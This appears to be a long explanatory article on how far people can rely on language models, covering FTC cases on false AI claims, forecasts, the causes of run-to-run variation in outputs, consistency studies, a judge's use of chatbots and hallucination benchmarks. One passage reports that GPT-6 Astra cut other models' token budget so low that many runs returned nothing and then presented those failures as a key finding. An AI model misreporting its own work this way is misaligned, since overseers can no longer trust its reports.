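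Zewe also reports a feedback loop, in which people who believed that the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly and received warmer replies. The detailed results give stronger evidence of a loop among people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, with messages from both sides becoming more negative as the conversation went on. Among those who thought it cared, there was some sign of warmer replies, but the users' own messages didn't reliably become warmer.

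The most recent evidence comes from an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Allison Chen and colleagues. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One explained how LLMs generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same introduction, narrator and explanation of how the models learn. Participants then rated the extent to which LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

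The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose by about half a point for both cognitive and emotional capacities, but did not reliably rise for bodily ones such as tiredness. The overall increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what they had heard. But 2.76 is still well below the middle of the scale, so few viewers can have come away thinking that LLMs have minds. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings, even when the video had not changed those ratings.

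Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 people and found the same effect on beliefs. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of replies from a made-up system called Theta. Half the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People gave the same answer as Theta about three times out of four, and which video they had seen made no detectable difference overall. The one exception was that people who had watched the video about the mechanism agreed with 57% of the replies that contradicted themselves, compared with 62% for participants as a whole.

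A brief message can therefore shift what people say about a chatbot's mind without much changing how they use its answers. People who watched the tool video, however, trusted LLMs' output more than people who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31 out of 7). A sales page that promises dependable, deterministic agents might also raise trust, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Action against false claims

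In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take action against companies that deceive their customers, announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes the campaign as aimed largely at "AI washing", or deceptive claims about what an AI can do. Three of the five cases involved dubious business opportunities, an old kind of deception, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Another was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and finalized its order against the company in early 2025.

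The remaining company, Rytr, sold a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the commissioners no longer thought the original complaint properly alleged a violation, and that Rytr agreed to the change. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first step under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan directed the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burden AI innovation.

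More reversals may follow, but the Rytr case is weak evidence that the FTC has lost interest in false advertising. The original complaint was about what customers could do with a tool that worked, and the commissioners' rejection of its legal theories doesn't protect a company that lies about its product. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The agency had accused them of falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

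It is easier to bring a case against a company that sells something it doesn't have than against one that sells a real chatbot and says little about its errors. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that deals with accuracy. As Fentonmiller (2026) summarizes it in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, the FTC reasons that AI companies market their products as helpful, so consumers expect answers that are as accurate as possible, and a company that steers its model towards another aim without saying so is probably deceiving them. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the warning covers companies that alter their models' output to comply with laws in Colorado and other states.

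Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court decisions on free speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers.

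The FTC's reasoning also depends on a claim about what the public expects, and the available evidence doesn't support it well. Few people in Enock and Margetts's British survey trusted a chatbot's information "very much". The idea of steering is difficult to apply too, because developers steer a model whenever they train it to follow instructions, refuse some requests or write politely.

### When the striking claims came true

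People who dismissed company leaders' predictions as sales talk have often been wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that something company leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

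Some forecasts were far off. In December 2024, the median estimate among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this kind of progress, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

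Todd had a stake in the result, because critics had accused him of falling for hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. But he published his own mistakes. For instance, he had forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it reached 94% by September. He may have been too optimistic about revenue. He also points out that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

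AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, gives a less flattering count. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions and graded four as misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth miss was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would become obsolete. These verdicts don't necessarily conflict with Todd's, because a forecast that comes true ten months late is a miss on the website but fairly good by his rule. The website also selects well-known predictions, which are probably rasher than most.

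Forecasts about ability also leave out most of what a user needs to know about reliability. A model needs to prove a famous conjecture only once, even if its first fifty attempts fail. The electrician will probably ask for her total once and send it to her accountant, so the first answer has to be right. The website's only correct forecast was that a model would reach gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which took a single competition. Three of its four misses were about AI taking over everyday work, where a system has to do the job acceptably day after day. Five forecasts are far too few to establish a pattern, and companies may be slow to adopt AI for other reasons, but unreliability would produce misses like these.

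## Will a language model give the same answer twice?

If you ask a chatbot the same question twice, you will rarely get exactly the same words, but you will often get the same answer. How often depends mainly on the question. Leading models usually repeat their answers to multiple-choice questions, while their recommendations, rankings and judgements vary more. Developers add some of this variation on purpose. The rest comes from the way computers round numbers and from changes in the product around the model.

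### Scores, probabilities and chance

The network is a fixed mathematical function from a text to a set of scores, one for every token that could come next. On paper, the same text always produces the same scores. Chance comes in afterwards, when software converts the scores into probabilities and samples from them. The conversion uses this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and p_i is the probability of choosing that token. The exponential function makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1.

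Suppose someone asks for the best month to visit Rome, and only three tokens have any real chance.

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| June | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| October | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between the scores before the model converts them into probabilities, which makes the leading token more likely. Two runs agree if both choose May, both choose June or both choose October. At a temperature of 1, the chance that they agree is 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09², or about 0.51. At 0.5, it is about 0.77.

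The longer the answer, the more likely two runs are to differ. If every token were as hard to predict as this one, two runs at a temperature of 1 would write the same ten tokens only about once in 800 attempts. Most tokens are much more predictable. For example, "much" almost always follows "thank you very". But even if two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, a 300-token reply would come out identical only about 5% of the time. After the first difference, the runs continue from different texts, so the scores for later tokens change too. A reply that recommends May, for instance, will go on to describe the weather in May. Two replies can still reach the same total even if their wording diverges in the first sentence.

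Chat windows don't usually offer a temperature setting, but programmers who connect their own software to a model often get one. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading, had models mark the homework of 23 students five times. With gpt-4.1, which accepts a temperature of zero, 65% of the students got the same total every time. With gpt-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, only 13% did, and a student's total could vary by up to five points. Temperature may not explain the whole gap, because the two models differ in other ways.

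*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers changed the temperature but kept the same model, gpt-4o-mini. When they repeated the same prompts at a temperature of 0.7, about 99% of the outputs were distinct. At zero, a surprisingly high 24% were still distinct.

### Why a temperature of zero isn't enough

Putting zero into the formula would mean dividing by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. This choice involves no randomness, so the output ought to be the same every time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, running five models ten times on each of eight tasks. None of the models had repeatable accuracy on all the tasks, and accuracy varied by up to 15% from run to run.

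The variation starts with rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits could get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it added them. Starting with 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a network does a huge number of additions to compute each token's score, and doing them in a different order can change the last digits. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores higher.

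In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, Horace He rejected a common explanation for why the order varied. A graphics chip works on many parts of a sum at once, and many programmers assumed that it added the parts in whatever order they finished. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had believed this too. The post describes a simple test in which a graphics chip does the same large multiplication a thousand times and gets exactly the same result each time.

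According to Thinking Machines, the order of addition depends mainly on how busy the server is. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. With a small batch, it may split one long sum among several parts of the chip that would otherwise be idle. The order changes from moment to moment because the number of requests does.

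The server is still deterministic in the strict sense, because the same set of requests would always produce the same outputs. But that set includes other people's requests, which a user can't see or repeat, so someone who types the same question twice does not give the server the same input both times.

Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model produced 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the physicist's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city.

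Thinking Machines then rewrote the parts of the software whose order of addition depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The repeatable software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts, the first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. Atil and colleagues had heard from industry insiders that this variation might be essential to using computers efficiently, and they didn't expect it to go away soon. It now seems that operators can remove it if they accept slower software.

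Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can make it give the same answer each time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, less than two weeks after Thinking Machines published its method. Thinking Machines supplied a demonstration for vLLM, a rival program. The guarantee has limits, because the hardware also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can alter a model's responses. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the start can change all the reasoning that follows.

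*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports what three companies were telling programmers at the time about getting consistent answers from their models. Google described its outputs at a temperature of zero as mostly deterministic, OpenAI recommended fixing the seed of the random draw to reduce variation, and Anthropic suggested running a prompt several times and comparing the results.

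Some services do repeat their answers exactly. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) put 1,273 questions to 13 models three times. Four models returned exactly the same probabilities for every option each time. Even the least consistent model chose the same option in all three runs on 92% of the questions. Outsiders can't be sure how the four services achieve this, though, because a company could save its first answer and resend it.

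### When the product changes

A chatbot's answer can change even if the model's own calculation is repeatable. The company may have replaced the model, the websites it searches may have changed, or a chatbot with a memory may have stored a new note about the user.

People outside the company that runs a model sometimes can't tell an update from ordinary variation in its answers. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested whether models would reject 30 problems that contained a flaw. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later run that began on 30 September 2026. The researchers couldn't determine whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the service or three runs had been too few to show how much its results vary.

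Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) ran the largest recent test of whole products, reported in *Ask Again*. In July 2026 they sent 200 questions that call for a list, such as a request for five robot vacuum cleaners suited to homes with pets, to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. They sent each question to each site fifty times from Germany and fifty times from the United States, for 60,000 responses in total. They didn't log in, so no stored notes about a user could affect the results.

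Answers rarely matched word for word. Two answers to the same question had different first items 32% of the time, which matters more than wording to someone choosing a vacuum cleaner. Sometimes the same items appeared in a different order, and sometimes the items changed.

Differences in web search explained little of this variation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues scored pairs of lists from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same items in the same order. ChatGPT's pairs averaged 0.73. When both answers came from the same search query and cited the same websites, the average was only 0.82. The researchers couldn't separate the remaining causes, which might include sampling, rounding, and experiments that the companies run on their users.

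### Different words or a different answer?

Atil and colleagues measured separately whether the whole text was the same and whether the answer inside it was. Answers to multiple-choice questions are easy to compare because each is a single letter.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At a low temperature, three small models were consistent on between 53% and 79% of general-knowledge questions, and three medium-sized models on 96% to 99%. Raising the temperature to 1 made little difference to the medium-sized models, but one small model's consistency fell from 53% to 11%.

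More capable models were also more consistent in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which used 1,037 questions from past American law school admission tests. Six large reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave the same letter all five times on 89% to 95% of questions. Two small models did so on only 35% and 45%.

Those models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar pattern on harder material. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on 226 questions about satellite images, asking each question three times. Each of the six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, was right in some runs and wrong in others on 11 to 28 questions (roughly 5% to 12%). GPT-6 Luna had mixed results on 100 questions. "AI gives a different answer every time" is therefore a poor description of the best models on questions with a definite answer, but a user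 who asks twenty such questions can expect that whether one or two answers are right will depend on chance.

Judgements vary much more. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked eight models to choose responses to international crises, running each prompt five times. The models made the same choice all five times on only 43% of the prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 11% of the prompts, the same model avoided any escalation in at least one run and chose a nuclear option in at least one other.

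Answers to opinion questions don't always vary this much. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked models to answer survey questions as a described person would. Over ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost perfectly consistent, but GPT-5.4-mini was much less consistent. The researchers had set the temperature to 0.2, and a detailed description of the respondent probably narrows the range of likely answers.

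Comparing free-text answers requires deciding when two of them count as the same. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked both models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they describe the chatbots as stable sources on the subject.

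This is encouraging, but the measure tends to produce high scores. It rescales scores from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, so a raw score of 0.86 becomes 0.93. Two answers about whether a mother can pass on the virus through breast milk might also score quite high even if one said yes and the other no, because they would share most of their vocabulary. Having a doctor check pairs of answers for contradictions would be a better test.

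In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave eight leading models the same 100 customer-support records ten times and asked ordinary office questions, such as what the top five reasons for the feedback were. Even with the steadiest eligible model, Claude Fable 5, about 62% of the themes in a typical pair of reports had no match in the other report. Some of these mismatches were differences in naming. In a second round, when the researchers relaxed their rule for treating two names as the same theme, Fable's figure fell from 55% to 36%. The remaining mismatches suggest that there are many reasonable ways to group the feedback, and that the models chose a new one each time.

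Bagal and colleagues also tested a system that had already sorted every record into stored categories. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, the share of unmatched themes dropped from 77% to 10%, and the counts for the matched themes were always identical. The electrician could similarly have the chatbot assign each receipt to a category once, then check the result and keep it in a spreadsheet. The categories might still be wrong, and sorting the receipts again might produce different ones, but receipts already in the spreadsheet would keep their categories when the electrician asked another question next month.

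### What repetition says about correctness

A model can be very consistent and still often be wrong. Mixtral, one of the medium-sized models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested, was consistent on 99% of questions at a low temperature, but consistently wrong on 29% of all questions. Someone who checked its answers by asking again would almost never have discovered a mistake.

Asking a second chatbot can reveal disagreement that repeating the question to the first would not. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues repeatedly asked chatbots for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every answer. Perplexity never mentioned it and named the same three other sports every time.

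Repeating a question is still a useful check on some models. Ku argues that the leading models' mistakes on the law school test are deterministic, so taking the most common of five answers can't correct them, but Ku's own figures don't fully support this. On the 1,037 past questions, GPT-5's first answer was wrong about 28 times, and the majority answer was right in 18 of those cases. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam and found that, when wrong, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same answer, whereas reasoning models' answers varied. If that holds more widely, a changed answer from a reasoning model is a good reason to check more closely, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence that it is right.

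### The judge who asked thirty times

In 2024 an American federal judge faced this problem in a criminal appeal. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a shop cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. The sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. In *United States v. Deleon*, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) held for the court that earlier decisions required the increase, although all three judges on the panel thought those decisions were wrong.

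Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a separate opinion about the phrase "physically restrained". Dictionaries define the two words separately but not together, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude what the phrase ordinarily means. Both described limiting someone's movement by force or with a device. When he asked Claude again, he got a slightly different answer, which, he wrote, "rocked me back on my heels a little bit". A printed dictionary would have given the same definition both times. He worried that the model might not accurately reflect how people use the phrase.

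Newsom had asked the second time in the same chat, so Claude's input included its first answer. He noticed this afterwards and ran a larger trial, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, in a new chat each time. The thirty answers differed in length, structure and examples, but he concluded that they all shared a "common core", which was that physical restraint requires bodily contact or a tangible object.

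He offered two reasons not to worry about the differences. The first was that companies set their chatbots to vary their answers, because most people want some variety when they are drafting or looking for ideas. This is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out rounding. The second was that people vary too. If you asked strangers in the street what "physically restrained" means, no two would use the same words, and the ordinary meaning would be whatever their answers had in common. So he came to see the variation as a point in the chatbots' favour.

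The comparison with strangers is weak because the thirty strangers learned English separately, whereas ten answers from Claude come from one set of weights, and any error in those weights can affect all ten. Newsom had hoped that repetition would show how confident a model was, and that consistent answers were more likely to be right. The evidence supports only a modest version of this. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), differences between repeated runs helped to predict which tasks GPT-4o would fail, with a score of 0.66 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues respond to proposals like Newsom's in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It*.

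Some of the differences that Newsom called marginal could also matter in court. The first of Claude's ten answers included "blocking their path" among its examples of physical restraint, but the answer that startled him listed only holding someone, using devices such as handcuffs, and confining someone to a limited space. A robber can block a doorway without touching anyone. Rosenbaum cites a case in which another appeals court upheld the longer sentence for robbers who had pointed guns at their victims and blocked one victim's path.

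Newsom also asked the chatbots only for a definition. He acknowledged that other researchers had given chatbots the facts of a case and asked them to decide it. That would have been a harder test of consistency, since models' answers vary more when they have to make a judgement. The thirty definitions don't show how often the chatbots would have disagreed about whether Deleon restrained the cashier.

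## Can anyone predict what a language model will get right?

A chatbot that always gave the same answer to the same question would still surprise people, because they would know only its answers to questions they had already asked. If the electrician's chatbot filed one parking receipt under travel every time she asked, she still wouldn't know how it would file a receipt for a ladder.

People have to judge what a language model will get right from what they have seen it do, as they do with each other. If a new colleague can do long division in her head, we assume she can add up a bill, but we don't conclude anything about her driving. This usually works because we know roughly which human abilities go together, but a language model's abilities don't always go together in the same way.

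### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make these judgements about language models. The questions came from two standard tests covering 79 kinds of task, including law, literature, mathematics and reasoning puzzles. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions, without being told the name of any model.

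When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate at all. This is reasonable, since a right answer about physics is little evidence of knowing Japanese literature. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used mostly those in the next round of the survey. They collected 18,972 examples in all. BERT also predicted the changes better than larger and newer models did, so people's judgements follow regular patterns that even a small model can learn.

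Vafa and colleagues argue that these patterns should affect how we compare models. An ordinary test gives every model the same questions, but in real life people choose what to ask, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. The performance that people actually get is therefore

Σ_x h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model and x is a question. The term h(x|f) is the share of people's requests to the model that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A better model answers more questions correctly, but it may also lead people to ask different questions. The paper illustrates this with two imaginary models.

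| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Model B | Right | Wrong | Right |

Model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Students learn single-variable calculus first, so anyone who sees B solve a multivariable problem will assume that it can solve single-variable problems too. If people use A only for arithmetic and B equally for all three subjects, all of A's answers will be right, but a third of B's will be wrong.

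Vafa and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible for any two such models, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. It is possible because people could in theory use the better model only for things it can't do, but the proof doesn't show that the reversal is common. For real models, the researchers used their predictions of people's judgements to estimate which questions people would give to each model. Larger models suited people's judgements better when mistakes were minor, but the order reversed when mistakes were serious, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose for them. After a few exchanges, people became overconfident about the largest models.

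People are probably more careful when mistakes would have serious consequences. But someone who uses a model only when they feel sure of it will still do badly if a few impressive answers have made them overconfident.

In this last step the researchers estimated people's choices rather than watching anyone use a chatbot for real work. Participants also judged from one answer at a time, whereas regular users have seen thousands. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would have little trouble with many of the test questions. They probably no longer make most of the mistakes behind the result, so researchers would need harder tasks to test whether people still misjudge models.

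### Proofs and office work

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Linford (2026), in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*, a draft of the proof in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could check a draft that long by reading it, but Alpöge also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and mathematicians reported that it passed.

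OpenAI used AI to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of the proof while the company had still not released the 1,147-page written version.

These are extraordinary achievements, but a model has to find a proof only once, and failed attempts do no harm because Lean rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing it sounds. Mathematicians still have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the original conjecture, which is a much smaller job. The electrician has no equivalent of Lean for her expenses. A program can check the total, but not whether the chatbot was right to count half the phone bill.

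OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, according to the company's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The research group Epoch AI asked the model to run a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the model then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do.

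Most people would expect anyone who can solve research-level mathematics to notice that they had cut the answers off. Vafa and colleagues studied this kind of inference, and here it fails with a model from 2026. People in the field call such uneven ability "jagged". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business professor Ethan Mollick has described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI". Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. If that is right, someone who tries both models on recipes and emails will learn very little about which one to trust with a harder job.

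The experiment was part of a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Epoch AI graded the results with a rubric listing the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to leave the task to the model. In October 2026 the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may be the easy ones.

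Epoch AI published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they top the index that Epoch AI compiles from standard tests. An employer who looked only at that index could easily have expected them to pass.

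"None" makes the models look less capable than they are, for two reasons. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If it removes tasks once models can do them, the models will always fail the tasks that are left. The standard is also high for a single attempt, since human employees keep their jobs when a colleague sends back a draft.

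Even so, a manager still has to check a model's work when it meets most of the requirements. Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. Someone has to find which third of the requirements the model missed, and for some tasks that may take nearly as long as doing the work.

### When a model doesn't know

If you look up a customer who isn't in a database, you get a message that there is no such customer. Anyone who thinks of a chatbot as a database might expect it to say when it doesn't know something, too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, tests whether they do this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many subjects that models can decline to answer. Right answers raise the net score, wrong answers lower it, and there is no penalty for declining. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model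 that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it excludes the questions a model answers correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

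So GPT-6.2 Astra does not get 59% of its answers wrong. Two imaginary models, one that guesses about as often as GPT-6.2 Astra and one that rarely guesses, show the difference.

| Out of 100 questions | Often guesses | Rarely guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 24 | 2 |
| Declined | 16 | 58 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 3% |
| Net score | 36 | 38 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 29% | 5% |

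The two models have nearly the same net score but suit different uses. The first gives one and a half times as many right answers as the second, but its user has to check every answer. The second leaves more than half of the questions unanswered, but its user can trust the answers more. The first is better for brainstorming or a pub quiz, and the second is better for questions about tenancy law.

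GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the first of these models. It answers more of the test's questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it usually offers an answer even when it doesn't have the right one. A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. The test also can't distinguish guesses from mistakes that the model had no sign of, because it records both as wrong answers.

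Scores from different dates are hard to compare because the questions have changed. When Artificial Analysis first ran the test, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed.

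Rates can also change quickly from one version to the next, so users may have to relearn when to trust a model. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. The new version answered more questions correctly, and its hallucination rate was 54%, down from 60%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

### The same task in different words

A model may be able to do a task and still fail because of how the request is worded. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular toolkit for building websites, tests models on programming tasks, running each one three times. One task was worded like the report of a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system and list the weaknesses they find. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every weakness in the same report. The project says Fable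 5 failed because it tended to mistake a security task for a security problem.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it directly by giving Fable 5 the same repairs in plainer words. Three attempts are also very few. According to the project, Fable completed about 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs and then "got unlucky" in the official one.

AA-Symmetry, a more systematic test from Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model's decision stays the same when testers reorder or reword the options, or negate the question. For example, a model that answers yes to "Should we pay this invoice?" should answer no to "Should we refuse to pay this invoice?" A model could contradict itself on these two questions even if it gave the same answer to each one every time.

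The Rails result suggests that developers can remove a particular sensitivity from one version to the next. It doesn't show that models in general have become less sensitive to wording. To show that, researchers would need to give old and new models the same tasks in several wordings and compare how much the results vary.

### Averages and trends

Predicting how many questions a model will get right is much easier than predicting which ones. Suppose a model has answered 90% of a large set of tax questions correctly. If its mistakes are independent of one another, it will get between 84 and 96 of the next hundred questions right about 95% of the time. A firm with ten thousand receipts to process can use the average to estimate how many errors to plan for, but an electrician with forty receipts can't use it to work out which ones to check.

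This kind of prediction works well if the new questions resemble the old ones. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the published questions in its AA-Omniscience benchmark with their scores on the questions it had kept private. The correlation was 0.991, where 1 would mean that one score predicted the other perfectly.

Scores are a poorer guide to work unlike the test. Hong and colleagues point out that standard tests favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test, as schools prepare students for an exam. Even a broad average hides differences between fields. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

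One of the safest predictions is that next year's models will do better on average. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find AI's work on real freelance projects, such as designing a building or editing a video, at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system met that standard on 2.5% of the projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that gain may come from the software around the models, which the testers had also improved.

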